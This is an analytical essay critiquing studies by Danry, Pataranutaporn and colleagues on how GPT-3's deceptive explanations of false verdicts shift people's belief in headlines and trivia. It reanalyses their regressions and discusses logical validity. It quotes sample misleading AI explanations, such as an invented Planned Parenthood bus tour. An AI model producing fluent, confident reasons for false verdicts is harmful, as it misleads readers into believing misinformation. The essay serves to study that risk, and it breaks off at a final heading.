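# Logical validity and peripheral cues in the acceptance of deceptive AI explanations

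## What makes an AI explanation deceptive, and what makes it logically invalid?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can judge whether a statement is true and give reasons for the judgement. Sometimes the judgement is wrong but the reasons sound good. Researchers in human-computer interaction want to know whether readers reject such reasons when the verdict does not follow from them, or accept them because the text is fluent and confident, or because it contains a reason of some kind.

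Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, using items such as the false headline "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". Planned Parenthood is an American organisation that provides abortions and other reproductive health care. The researchers had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, complete the sentence "This is TRUE because...". GPT-3 wrote that Planned Parenthood had announced a nationwide bus tour to publicise a campaign called "Abortion Without Apology", with stops in Raleigh and other cities.

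A reader who follows the news closely might know that there was no such announcement, and then the reasons hardly matter. Another reader might doubt the bus tour. But even a reader who knows nothing about either, or about Planned Parenthood, can check whether the reason supports the verdict, and object that a tour with a different name and no date does not show that anybody announced an "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2.

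### What "deceptive" means

A deceptive explanation is the reasoning an AI system gives for a false verdict, meaning that it calls a false statement true or a true one false. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the version of the study presented at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, uses this definition. An honest explanation gives reasons for a correct verdict. Both terms apply regardless of intent. GPT-3, for example, wrote about Planned Parenthood by continuing a sentence that the researchers had begun, without aiming to change anyone's opinion of the organization. Outside the laboratory, Danry and colleagues point out, misleading explanations can come from bad actors, hallucination (the model makes up facts), weak reasoning, or sycophancy, a tendency to match users' beliefs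 that models can pick up when developers train them on human feedback.

Since the definition depends only on the verdict, changing the answer key turns an honest explanation into a deceptive one. The 2024 preprint does this by accident in one illustration, which treats the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true and therefore presents the explanation that black boxes are bright orange as deceptive. The list of Danry and colleagues' stimuli at the end of the same preprint correctly counts the statement as false and the explanation as honest.

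A bare label is a verdict without reasons, such as "This is true" or "This is false". The papers call it a classification. It is a useful comparison because a reader may follow an AI system's verdict without looking at the reasons. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a web page about the project, describes a design in which some participants received only the label and others received the label with an explanation. Comparing the two groups isolates the effect of the explanation.

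There is another use of "deceptive explanation", and it is easy to confuse with this one. In research on explainable AI, an explanation is supposed to be an account of how a system reached its output. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, call an explanation deceptive when it misstates that process. They study systems that classify texts and that attach to each word a relevance score, a number for how strongly the word counted towards the decision. Suppose that a hiring system relies on an applicant's gender and its operator strips the gendered words out of the explanation. The explanation is then deceptive in their sense, even if the applicant was the right person for the job. To measure the deception they compare the reported scores with those of a trusted reference method:

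fidelity = 1 − ‖reference scores − reported scores‖ / ‖reference scores‖

The result is 1 when the two sets of scores match and falls as they diverge. Whether the decision was correct does not affect the result. Schneider and colleagues also allow for a deceiver who tampers with the decision itself, such as a doctor who replaces the model's recommended treatment with one that takes less effort and presents it as the model's. The decision and the explanation can each be truthful or untruthful, which gives four cases. In all four, "truthful" means faithful to the model, whether or not the model is right.

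So an explanation can be deceptive in one sense but not the other. The hiring explanation misreports the process behind what may be a good decision. A system could also accurately report that some text about a bus tour led it to call the Abort-a-Palooza headline true, and Danry and colleagues would still count that explanation as deceptive because the headline is false. With the GPT-3 texts, the model had not reached a verdict. The researchers put the verdict into the prompt, and the model then wrote an argument for it.

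Danry and colleagues call such texts "pseudo-explanations" and remark that the line between explaining a process and merely sounding explanatory blurs with language models. Their own early work blurs it too. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022) opens with the ways in which systems explain "how they arrive at their classifications", then sorts explanations by whether the verdict is right. The problem is not confined to chatbots. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) calls the whole field of explainable AI a "perfect melting pot" for deceptive explanations. Someone deciding whether to believe a headline usually can't inspect the system's inner process, but they can examine the argument on the screen.

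### Validity, truth and soundness

In an AI explanation, the reasons are the premises of an argument and the verdict is its conclusion. The argument is logically valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true.

Danry and colleagues do not use the notion of soundness, but it helps show what is wrong with deceptive explanations. A sound argument always has a true conclusion, so a deceptive explanation, whose conclusion is false by definition, cannot be sound. Each one contains a false premise or a gap in the logic, and some contain both.

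Validity and the truth of the verdict are otherwise independent. The stimulus list labels every explanation as valid or invalid and includes items for all four combinations of validity and truth.

| | The verdict is true (honest explanation) | The verdict is false (deceptive explanation) |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Statement: "Meryl Streep has won no Academy Awards." Verdict: false. Reason: she has won three Oscars and received 21 nominations. | The same statement. Verdict: true. Reason: she "hasn't won any Academy Awards", although she has one nomination. |
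| Invalid | Headline: Newsmax plans to expand, to capitalise on support for Trump and anger at Fox News. Verdict: true. Reason: Newsmax has vocally supported Trump and has hired his former campaign manager. | Headline: Planned Parenthood announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. Verdict: true. Reason: it announced a bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign. |

The honest Streep explanation is sound because its premise is true and someone who has won three Oscars cannot have won none. The deceptive one is also valid, because it repeats the statement and every statement implies itself. Its only fault is that its premise is false, and a reader needs to know something about Streep to see that. A deceptive explanation can also be valid without repeating the statement. For the true statement that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators, GPT-3 generated the objection that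 it has only 44. If the building had only 44, the statement would be false. A valid argument for a false conclusion always has at least one false premise, so anyone who knows that the statement is true can infer that the figure of 44 is wrong.

The invalid items are labelled invalid whether their premises are true or false. Even if Planned Parenthood did plan a bus tour, the headline would not follow. A news channel's enthusiasm for Trump or its choice of staff also doesn't imply that the channel plans to expand. Yet Newsmax did have such plans, according to the list, so in this case a bad argument accompanies a correct verdict. A reader who took the weakness of the argument as a sign that the headline was false would end up further from the truth.

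Ordinary arguments also leave premises unstated, which makes validity harder to judge than the definition suggests. One could repair the bus-tour argument by adding a premise: if Planned Parenthood announced this tour, then it announced "Abort-a-Palooza" on April 2. The argument would then be valid, but the fault would lie in the added premise. A hurried reader may unknowingly do something similar by assuming that the tour is the event in the headline under another name. Anyone who labels such texts has to decide how much to fill in. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues report that each author independently broke the headlines and explanations down into premises, conclusions and inferences, following a method from Alec Fisher's book *The Logic of Real Arguments*. Some of the resulting labels are open to dispute.

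### What readers respond to

Validity is a property of the argument and doesn't depend on whether anyone notices it. Perceived support is how far readers think the premises back the conclusion, so even an invalid argument can have it. The bus tour example might well have a lot of perceived support, since it involves the right organisation, an announcement and a campaign about abortion.

To estimate this quantity, Danry and colleagues had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, split each explanation into premises and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely the general public would be to believe that each premise supported the verdict. They averaged these estimates to get the explanation's score, which they call "perceived logical validity". The name is unfortunate because the scores are a language model's guesses about the public rather than judgments from the participants, and because scoring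 premises one at a time cannot capture validity, even in principle. For example, "Every capital city has a zoo" and "Paris is a capital city" together imply that Paris has a zoo, but neither does so alone.

A reader can also accept an explanation without weighing its premises. A peripheral cue is a feature that can sway a judgement this way, such as a confident tone or an expert source. The term comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that separates the influence of arguments from the influence of such cues. Danry and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that blames the climate crisis on vaccine production and cites two processes, lyophilization and chromatography. Vaccine makers do use both, but there is no evidence that either causes significant greenhouse gas emissions. A reader who is persuaded by the technical vocabulary is responding to a cue and has not begun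 to weigh the argument, for example by asking how much gas these processes release. The mention of Raleigh in the bus-tour text may also be a cue, because it makes the text read like a news report but adds nothing to the case for an announcement on April 2.

The same words can be a cue for one reader and evidence for another. One honest explanation on the list attributes President Biden's plan for a minimum tax on billionaires to "a senior administration official". One reader may find the phrase reassuring and move on, while another may consider whether such an official would know.

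### What the authors mean by "logically valid"

Danry and colleagues define validity in several ways across their publications, and the definitions are not equivalent. The most careful one appears in the results sections of both the preprint and the CHI paper. Under this definition, an explanation is valid when its truth "necessarily implies" the truth of the verdict, and invalid when the truth of the verdict is independent of the truth of the explanation.

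The first half of this definition is standard, but the second half does not cover every explanation that fails the first. Let P(V) be the probability that the verdict is true, and P(V | E) the probability that it is true given that the explanation's premises are true. If the premises imply the verdict, then P(V | E) = 1. If the two are independent, then P(V | E) = P(V), and the premises make no difference. What we normally call evidence falls between these cases, because the premises raise the probability of the verdict without making it certain. Under this definition, an explanation of this kind is neither valid nor invalid.

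Some explanations fall into this gap. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the honest explanation is that Biden was in Poland in March. The list labels it invalid, which is correct by the strict test, because a president can travel to Poland without meeting a soldier. But visiting troops in Poland requires going there, so learning that he went should make the headline more credible. The same is true of the headline that the Florida House had passed a bill creating an election police force, which GPT-3 defended by pointing out that the bill creates an office called "Election Crimes and Security". In both cases the label fits the test of implication but not the test of independence.

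Elsewhere in the CHI paper, Danry and colleagues describe valid explanations as "directly supporting the claim" and invalid ones as merely appearing to support it. Unlike implication, support comes in degrees, so the explanation about the trip to Poland could reasonably count as valid under this wording.

The abstract of the preprint gives a stranger definition, treating validity as a question of whether the explanation "has a causal effect on the truthfulness of the AI's classification". Perhaps Danry and colleagues only mean that the explanation makes a difference to whether the verdict is true. Taken literally, the definition confuses a logical relation between statements with a causal relation between events. For example, GPT-3 cited a photograph of the execution to defend the false headline that Dick Cheney was hanged at Guantanamo Bay. A genuine photograph would be excellent evidence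 of the hanging, but it would be an effect of the hanging, not its cause. In the Newsmax item, by contrast, the channel's support for Trump could easily be among the causes of a plan to profit from his supporters, yet the list labels that explanation invalid.

MIT Media Lab's project page describes invalid explanations as those that "were unrelated to the news title". This fits some of the items, such as the explanation for a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce. GPT-3 produced a quotation about Hillary Clinton's election amounting to a third Obama term, which has nothing to do with divorce. The description does not fit the bus tour explanation, which is closely related to its headline but does not establish it.

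The choice of wording affects what one can conclude from the main experiment, in which participants believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. The list gives the same label to the quotation about Clinton and the bus tour, although a reader can reject the quotation just by noticing that the subject has changed. Rejecting the bus tour for its logic requires following an explanation that is on topic, plausible and detailed, and seeing that it does not establish the verdict.

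## What did the main experiment on deceptive AI explanations find?

In the main experiment, people who read a deceptive explanation believed false headlines more, and true headlines less, than people who saw only the wrong label. The difference was about a quarter of a point in each direction on a scale from 1 to 5. Danry and colleagues report larger figures in their text, but several of these measure something else. The comparison with bare labels has stronger support than the claim in their title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones.

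### How the experiment worked

Danry and colleagues gave GPT-3 twelve examples from LIAR-PLUS, a public collection of short political statements with justifications from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. They then had it complete "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." to produce five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. They ranked the explanations by closeness in meaning to the headline and by how little they repeated words, kept the top-ranked ones, and checked the facts and logic themselves. Then they dropped items at random until valid and invalid explanations were roughly balanced. That left 28 headlines, 17 true and 11 false, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. They built a second set of 28 trivia statements the same way, from a quiz in *Cosmopolitan*.

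Because of the filtering, participants did not read typical GPT-3 output. Danry and colleagues wanted to see what deceptive explanations can do "even when at their best". Their argument that anyone running a misinformation campaign would also pick the best texts seems fair. They also say that the filter has no selection bias because it is automatic, but that can only be true of the ranking, since people did the checking. The honest and deceptive texts did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

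The researchers recruited US citizens through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 statements in random order and rated their belief in each on a slider from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). The AI's feedback then appeared, and the participant could revise the rating. The slider started at the earlier rating, so leaving it alone counted as no change in belief. Participants also rated their own knowledge of the topic. On average, half of the feedback was wrong, and the researchers told participants only at the end that some of it had been deceptive.

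Each participant saw either headlines or trivia and received feedback as either a bare label or a label with an explanation, with both assigned at random. Everyone received a mix of honest and deceptive feedback, so the effects of the two can be compared within the same person. Comparing explanations with bare labels means comparing different people.

### Why the number of participants varies

The preprint and the CHI paper describe the same experiment, although the preprint reports 1,192 participants and the CHI paper 589. The preprint covers both halves of the experiment. In the headline half, 289 people saw bare labels and 300 saw explanations (589 in total). In the trivia half, 299 saw bare labels and 311 saw explanations (610 in total). The CHI paper bases its argument on the headline half and reports the same coefficients for it as the preprint, so it should not count as a replication.

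The two halves add up to 1,199 people, but Danry and colleagues report that 1,192 passed an attention check. Their regressions use all 1,199, and they do not account for the other seven. The CHI paper's methods section also carries over an old figure, 23,840 observations from 589 people. Since each person rated 20 statements, the correct total is 11,780, as given in the abstract. These discrepancies do not change the results much.

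Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues released the data in July 2023, before either paper came out. Their repository, *deceptive-ai*, also includes the analysis code and every participant's raw ratings.

### What an explanation adds to a wrong label

Danry and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the ratings that participants gave after the feedback. For headlines it comes to:

rating = 1.68 + 1.94T − 0.07E + 0.71D + 0.22ET − 1.72DT + 0.32DE − 0.72DET

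T is 1 if the headline is true, E is 1 if the participant saw an explanation, and D is 1 if the AI's verdict was wrong. Each is 0 otherwise. For a false headline with a deceptive bare label, only D is 1, so the predicted rating is 1.68 + 0.71 = 2.39. For a true headline with a deceptive explanation, all three are 1, so the predicted rating is the sum of the whole row, 2.36.

| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | True minus false |
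|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bare label | 1.68 | 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive bare label | 2.39 | 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 | −0.28 |

Adding a deceptive explanation to a deceptive label raised belief in false headlines from 2.39 to 2.64 and lowered belief in true ones from 2.61 to 2.36. Each change was 0.25 points, about 6% of the length of the scale. Adding an honest explanation to an honest label had a smaller effect, 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones.

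The last column measures discernment. With a correct label, participants rated true headlines almost two points above false ones. A wrong label by itself nearly closed that gap, and a wrong label with an explanation reversed it, so on average participants believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones. They did not become convinced of the false headlines, however, since the average rating of 2.64 is still below the midpoint of the scale.

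Compared with a right label, a wrong label lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 points (from 3.62 to 2.61) and raised belief in false ones by 0.71. Danry and colleagues write that deceptive labels decreased belief in true headlines and give the coefficient −1.72, which readers can easily mistake for the size of that decrease. The coefficient is an interaction, which measures how much the effect of a wrong label differs between true and false headlines. The difference between a 1.01-point decrease and a 0.71-point increase is 1.72.

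The −0.72 that the paper gives as the effect of explanations on belief in true headlines is an interaction, which measures how much explanations widened the difference between a wrong verdict's effects on true and false headlines. With bare labels, a wrong verdict lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01 compared with a right one. With explanations it lowered belief by 1.41, so the effect grew by 0.40. For false headlines, where a wrong verdict raised belief, the effect grew from 0.71 to 1.03, or by 0.32. Because the two effects point in opposite directions, the difference between them grew by 0.72. This is a sensible test of whether explanations make deception more damaging to discernment, and the result is highly significant (p = 0.0001), but it does not mean that a deceptive explanation lowered belief in a true headline by another 0.72 points. The p value is also for the interaction, and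 the regression table gives no standard error for the two changes of 0.25.

### Were deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

For this claim, Danry and colleagues instead measured the distance between each participant's ratings before and after the feedback. Honest explanations moved ratings of false headlines by an average of 0.39, and deceptive explanations moved them by 0.68, a difference of 0.29. For true headlines the averages were 0.54 and 0.94, a difference of 0.40. (The table labels these two columns "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", but the text and the number of observations show that they hold false and true headlines.) Danry and colleagues had not publicly committed to this comparison in advance by preregistering it. The phrase "more often" in the CHI title also doesn't fit this measure well, because an average distance doesn't show how many people changed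 their minds.

An obvious objection is that if participants are mostly right before they see an explanation, deceptive explanations will change their ratings more than honest ones even when they are no more persuasive. For example, if someone reads "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO", thinks it is nonsense and rates it 1, an honest explanation cannot lower that rating, while a deceptive one can raise it by up to four points.

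The final ratings and the average change in ratings indicate how accurate participants were before they saw an explanation. False headlines averaged 1.61 after honest explanations, with an average change of 0.39, so their starting average was at most 2.00. They averaged 2.64 after deceptive explanations, with an average change of 0.68, so their starting average was at least 1.96. Random assignment should make the starting averages roughly equal for both types of explanation, and if they were equal, false headlines started at about 2.0. The same reasoning puts the starting average for true headlines between 3.23 and 3.30. Because these ranges are so narrow, hardly any of the movement can have gone against the AI's verdict.

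In the paper's appendix, Danry and colleagues report that accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after deceptive explanations than without feedback, whereas these starting points imply a drop of about 20. However, the F statistic they report for this difference is −36, and F cannot be negative, so that passage must contain a mistake.

Participants leaned toward the correct answer at the start, clearly for false headlines and slightly for true ones, so honest explanations had less room to move them. Dividing each shift by the distance left to the end of the scale roughly corrects for this. The same calculation is possible for an earlier experiment by the same group.

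The main experiment appears in the 2022 extended abstract, whose title calls deceptive systems "just as convincing" as honest ones. Danry and colleagues had 128 people judge 14 headlines before and after reading a GPT-3 explanation, which they were told came from either a human fact-checker or an AI fact-checking system. The experiment did not test labels without explanations. Before the explanations, accuracy was 62.7% on false headlines and 53.1% on true ones. Honest explanations raised it to 79.3% and 83.9%, and deceptive ones lowered it to 25.8% and 41.7%. Averaged over the two kinds of headline, honest and deceptive explanations each moved accuracy by about 24 points, which fits the title. Whether participants thought a human or an AI had written the explanation made no significant difference.

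| Share of the available distance that ratings moved | Main experiment | 2022 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 39% | 45% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 22% | 59% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 31% | 66% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 41% | 21% |

The figures for 2022 assume that accuracy was the rating's position on the scale. In the main experiment, correcting for how far ratings could move reverses the result for false headlines, with honest explanations moving ratings through a larger share of the available distance than deceptive ones. For true headlines, deceptive explanations still have the larger effect, but the difference is smaller.

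The 2022 study found the opposite of the main experiment on both counts. Even without the correction, honest explanations moved accuracy on true headlines by 31 points and deceptive ones by 11. Between the two studies, Danry and colleagues doubled the number of headlines, recruited more than four times as many people to rate them, added the bare labels and dropped the human fact-checker. They also began to compare how far explanations moved people, and changed the title to say "more convincing". The bigger experiment deserves more weight, but with at most 28 headlines, the results depend a good deal on which headlines and explanations were included.

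Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may persuade people for the same reasons that false news spreads, which are novelty and emotional content. They did not test this, and for false headlines the participants' starting points are enough to explain the pattern. Dividing averages corrects for those starting points only crudely, because it ignores how many individuals were already at the end of the scale. A regression that includes each person's first rating would be better and could be run on the public data.

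### Who resisted?

At the end of the task, participants answered three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures how well people resist the first answer that comes to mind. Earlier research had linked high scores to spotting false news. Danry and colleagues found no significant link between the scores and the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without an explanation. In the regression, someone who scored one standard deviation above average rated a false headline with a deceptive explanation 0.05 points lower than the average participant, and a true one 0.01 points higher. Danry and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: reflective people may already have been as good as they could be at telling true headlines from false, or people may defer to something that looks like an AI fact-checker. The second fits the results better, because participants' ratings ended up so far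 from the truth. However, a three-question test is imprecise and could miss a modest effect.

Participants who reported more trust in the AI followed its wrong verdicts more closely. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with a rating 0.32 points higher for a false headline with a deceptive label, and 0.35 points higher when the label came with an explanation. Since the two figures are nearly the same, trust does not explain the added effect of the explanations. Trust may not even have caused participants to follow the verdicts, because the trust questions came after the task, and people who had just accepted a run of verdicts may have reported trusting the system for that reason.

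The paper also concludes that people who consider themselves knowledgeable "might even be more susceptible" to deceptive explanations of false headlines. The evidence is another interaction coefficient, 0.18 (p = 0.02), whose meaning depends on the rest of the regression. With a deceptive bare label, participants one standard deviation above average in self-rated knowledge believed a false headline 0.16 points less than the average participant. With a deceptive explanation, they believed it 0.05 points less. The explanation removed most of their advantage but did not make them more gullible than average. On true headlines they kept most of their advantage, believing them 0.21 points more than the average participant when given a deceptive explanation.

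The timing of the knowledge ratings is also a problem, because participants gave them after seeing the feedback. Someone who has read a confident paragraph about Sheldon Adelson's plans for a resort in Texas may well feel better informed about Texan casinos, so the explanation could have raised both the belief and the feeling of knowledge. In its summary of the project, MIT Media Lab is more careful than the paper on this point, claiming only that knowledge and trust did not fully counteract the effect of deceptive explanations.

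### Trivia

In the trivia half of the experiment, deceptive explanations had no significant effect beyond that of the label. The same calculation as for headlines, with Danry and colleagues' coefficients for trivia, gives these ratings:

| Feedback | False trivia | True trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bare label | 2.29 | 3.81 |
| Honest explanation | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Deceptive bare label | 3.48 | 2.43 |
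| Deceptive explanation | 3.47 | 2.25 |

Wrong labels influenced belief more for trivia than for headlines. False trivia items labelled only "This is TRUE" were rated 3.48, above the midpoint of the belief scale, whereas false headlines did not rise above it even with a full explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest that people take the AI's word on trivia because less is at stake, but want a reason before changing their minds about news, which matters to them personally. The size of the label effect is consistent with that. The researchers also point out that participants reported knowing less about the false trivia than the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 on a five-point scale). But participants reported the same knowledge of the true trivia and the true headlines (2.28), so lack of knowledge can't fully explain the difference.

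The trivia explanations may have been worse. GPT-3's explanation for denying that Australia is wider than the moon gave the moon a width of 2,159,000 kilometres. Its explanation for the claim that K is worth four points in Scrabble was that every consonant except B is worth four, which Scrabble players would know is wrong. Reasons like these might have made readers doubt a label they were otherwise ready to accept.

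It is also possible that headlines and trivia do not differ. The coefficient for what explanations add to deception is 0.32 for false headlines and 0.01 for false trivia, with standard errors of 0.12 and 0.15. The gap between them is about 1.6 times its own standard error, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The gap between the headline coefficient of −0.72 and its trivia counterpart, −0.28, is about 1.5 times its standard error. The experiment therefore found an added effect of explanations for headlines and not for trivia, but did not show that the two domains differ. The CHI paper gives the trivia results only in its appendix tables, so readers of the main text alone will not learn that the effect failed to appear in half of the experiment.

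All these figures average over valid and invalid explanations. Participants believed false headlines less after invalid deceptive explanations, but there was no significant corresponding effect for true headlines or trivia.

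## How much weight can the finding on logical validity bear?

Danry and colleagues conclude from the main experiment that logic protects readers. In the discussion section of the CHI paper, they report finding no effect of invalid deceptive explanations on belief in false headlines, and they recommend training people to recognise invalid arguments. MIT Media Lab lists the importance of logical validity among the project's main findings.

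The evidence is a regression coefficient of −0.35 (p = 0.02) for false headlines. The researchers found no reliable effect for true headlines or trivia. The coefficient is hard to interpret because about half of the ratings behind it seem to come from people who never saw an explanation, and because it compares four headlines with seven different ones.

### What the coefficient measures

Danry and colleagues fitted this regression to the ratings that participants gave after the feedback:

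rating = 1.66 + 2.04T + 0.92D + 0.12I − 2.14DT − 0.10IT − 0.35DI + 0.31DIT

As before, T is 1 if the headline is true and D is 1 if the AI's verdict was wrong. I (invalidity) is 1 for an invalid explanation and 0 for a valid one, according to the note under the regression table.

On that coding, the predicted rating of a false headline is 2.58 with a valid deceptive explanation (1.66 + 0.92) and 2.35 with an invalid one (2.58 + 0.12 − 0.35), so invalidity lowered belief by 0.23 points. The rest of the −0.35, about a third, comes from the honest explanations, where invalidity raised the average rating of false headlines from 1.66 to 1.78. An honest explanation of a false headline argues that it is false, so the higher rating means that the invalid explanations persuaded people less. Both changes fit the idea that bad arguments are less persuasive, but only the 0.23-point drop measures how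 invalidity affects deceptive explanations.

For true headlines, the predicted ratings are 2.48 with a valid deceptive explanation and 2.46 with an invalid one. A deceptive explanation argues that a true headline is false, so if invalidity weakened it, belief should have been higher with the invalid ones, but it was very slightly lower. Both papers give the coefficient for true headlines as −0.31 in the text and 0.31 in the table, and only the positive sign fits the other figures. Its p value of 0.13 tests whether the interaction for false headlines (−0.35) differs from the one for true headlines (−0.35 + 0.31 = −0.04), which is not the comparison described in the text. Neither paper tests whether −0.04 differs from zero, though it is clearly small.

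The wording of the result has also caused some confusion. The preprint says at one point that invalid deceptive explanations "significantly increase" belief in false headlines, the reverse of the actual finding. The CHI paper corrects this, but its heading for the result says that invalid explanations "decrease people's beliefs", which is true only in comparison with valid ones. A rating of 2.35 is still well above the ratings false headlines received with honest feedback, and above the average of about 2.0 before any feedback.

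### Who was in the regression?

The methods section describes the coding differently from the note under the table. Danry and colleagues write there that they standardised the validity variable, which means they subtracted its average and divided by its standard deviation. In the stimulus list, 28 of the 56 headline explanations are invalid, so standardising turns "invalid" into about +1 and "valid" into about −1. The gap between them is then twice as large as under the coding in the note.

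The text and the table are also inconsistent about which ratings the researchers analysed. According to the text, they used only ratings where participants saw an explanation, of which there are 6,000. The table lists 11,780, the total for all participants, including those who saw only a label.

The averages from the experiment's main regression show which description is right. They fit only if the validity variable was standardised and the regression covered all 589 people. False headlines with a deceptive explanation averaged 2.64. If the validity regression covered only people who saw explanations, 2.64 would have to lie between its predictions for valid and invalid explanations, but with the 0/1 coding it lies above both (2.58 and 2.35). With the bare-label participants included, the average to match is 2.52. Four of the deceptive explanations of false headlines are valid and seven are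 invalid, and the predictions weighted by those numbers average 2.43 with the 0/1 coding and 2.52 with the standardised one. For honest feedback on false headlines, the average to match is 1.64, and the predictions are 1.71 with the 0/1 coding and 1.65 with the standardised one. Another hint is that the preprint gives the validity coefficient for trivia as −0.26 in its text and −0.13, exactly half, in its table.

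| Headline and feedback | Valid (0/1 coding) | Invalid (0/1 coding) | Valid (standardised) | Invalid (standardised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, honest | 1.66 | 1.78 | 1.54 | 1.78 |
| False, deceptive | 2.58 | 2.35 | 2.81 | 2.35 |
| True, honest | 3.70 | 3.72 | 3.68 | 3.72 |
| True, deceptive | 2.48 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.46 |

So the gap for false headlines with deceptive feedback is probably 0.46 points rather than 0.23. A larger gap would strengthen the finding, but this one includes ratings from the bare-label group, who saw no explanations and so could not have responded to their logic. For example, a participant in that group might have seen "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" labelled "This is TRUE". The regression counts that person's rating towards the invalid explanations, because the explanation that other participants saw for the same verdict was invalid. If the bare-label group also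 believed the four headlines with valid explanations more than the other seven, some of the 0.46 comes from differences between the headlines rather than from the validity of the explanations.

The published averages do not show how much. They are compatible with the CHI paper's claim, and equally with validity having no effect at all:

| | Four headlines, label only | Same four, valid explanation | Seven headlines, label only | Same seven, invalid explanation |
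|---|---|---|---|---|
| If invalid explanations add nothing to the label | 2.46 | 3.15 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| If validity makes no difference | 2.68 | 2.93 | 2.22 | 2.47 |

These ratings are hypothetical and assume that participants saw each headline equally often. Both rows reproduce the averages of 2.39 for deceptive labels and 2.64 for deceptive explanations, as well as the 2.81 and 2.35 from the validity regression. In the upper row, a valid explanation adds 0.69 points to the label's rating and an invalid one adds nothing. In the lower row, every explanation adds 0.25 points, and people find the four headlines easier to believe. Many other combinations would fit equally well.

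An invalid explanation may add nothing to the label, but comparing the 2.35 for invalid explanations with the 2.39 for bare labels can't establish this. The 2.39 is an average over all eleven false headlines, while the 2.35 covers seven of them and already includes people who saw only the label. The right comparison is with bare-label ratings of the same seven headlines, which neither paper reports. Even if that comparison supported the CHI paper's claim, readers would not be safe from invalid explanations, because the wrong label that comes with them misleads people by itself.

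This part of the problem is easy to fix with the data that Danry and colleagues released. For each false headline, one could subtract the average rating with a deceptive label from the average rating with a deceptive explanation, and then check whether the difference is larger for the four headlines with valid explanations. The subtraction would mostly cancel out differences in how believable the headlines are.

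### Four headlines against seven

Without that subtraction, believability is a serious problem, because each headline has only one deceptive explanation, so no false claim was shown with both a valid and an invalid argument. Comparing valid with invalid explanations therefore also means comparing different headlines, such as "Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete facebook" and the one about Cheney. A billionaire's offer to buy a company is ordinary business news, even if the plan to delete it is odd. The hanging of a former vice president would be such big news that most people would expect to have heard of it already. The Musk headline would probably get higher ratings whatever explanation came with it.

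The regression also includes honest feedback on the same headlines. This would remove the difference if the honest and deceptive explanations of each headline were either both valid or both invalid, but for six of the eleven false headlines, one is valid and the other is not. For the Musk headline, the deceptive explanation is valid and the honest one is invalid. If people find the headline believable, it raises the averages for valid deceptive explanations and invalid honest ones. Four headlines have the opposite pattern: "Abort-a-Palooza", the Obamas' divorce, and two about President Biden lacking the nuclear codes. If people find these hard to believe, they lower the averages for invalid deceptive explanations and valid honest ones. Each of these shifts makes the coefficient more negative, so a result like −0.35 could arise from the headlines alone, even if nobody paid attention to the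 logic.

The small number of headlines also affects the p value. The coefficient is based on about 2,300 ratings of false headlines with a deceptive verdict and a similar number with an honest one. But more ratings of the Musk headline only make the estimate of how people respond to that headline more precise, without showing whether it is typical of headlines with valid explanations. If its average rating had been one point lower, the valid group's average would have dropped by a quarter of a point, more than half of the 0.46-point gap.

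Danry and colleagues did allow for this in principle, by clustering their standard errors by participant and by headline. Clustering by headline accounts for the tendency of ratings of the same headline to err in the same direction. But the method needs a fair number of headlines to estimate how much they vary, and with few clusters it usually underestimates the uncertainty. The coefficient is 2.5 standard errors from zero. Treating the eleven headlines as the sample and using a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives a p value of about 0.03. Because one side of the comparison contains only four headlines, the effective number of degrees of freedom may be lower, and with four degrees of freedom p would be about 0.07. A simple alternative would be to recompute the gap for each of the 330 ways of picking four headlines out of eleven and count how often it is at least as large as the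 observed gap. That would give a more trustworthy p value, although it could not separate validity from believability.

The researchers also tested whether several other factors, such as cognitive reflection, trust and prior knowledge, changed the effect of deception, each for both headlines and trivia. With that many tests, a p value of 0.02 is not very surprising. Danry and colleagues mark some of their results as not preregistered but leave the one on logical validity unmarked, so they seem to have planned it. However, the abstract they published with the data in 2023 lists only cognitive reflection, trust and knowledge as factors they investigated.

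The comparison is better balanced for true headlines, which had ten valid and seven invalid deceptive explanations, and there validity made almost no difference. The CHI paper suggests that the contrast arises because people are harder to convince of something false, so they need a logical explanation. The stimulus list suggests a simpler reason. Five of the ten valid explanations open by flatly denying the headline, as in "Biden has never visited troops in Poland" or "The Florida House did not pass a bill creating an election police force". Such a denial is valid because it amounts to the verdict itself, but it adds little to the label "This is FALSE". Validity could therefore fail to help these explanations even among readers who are quite good at logic.

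### Are the labels right?

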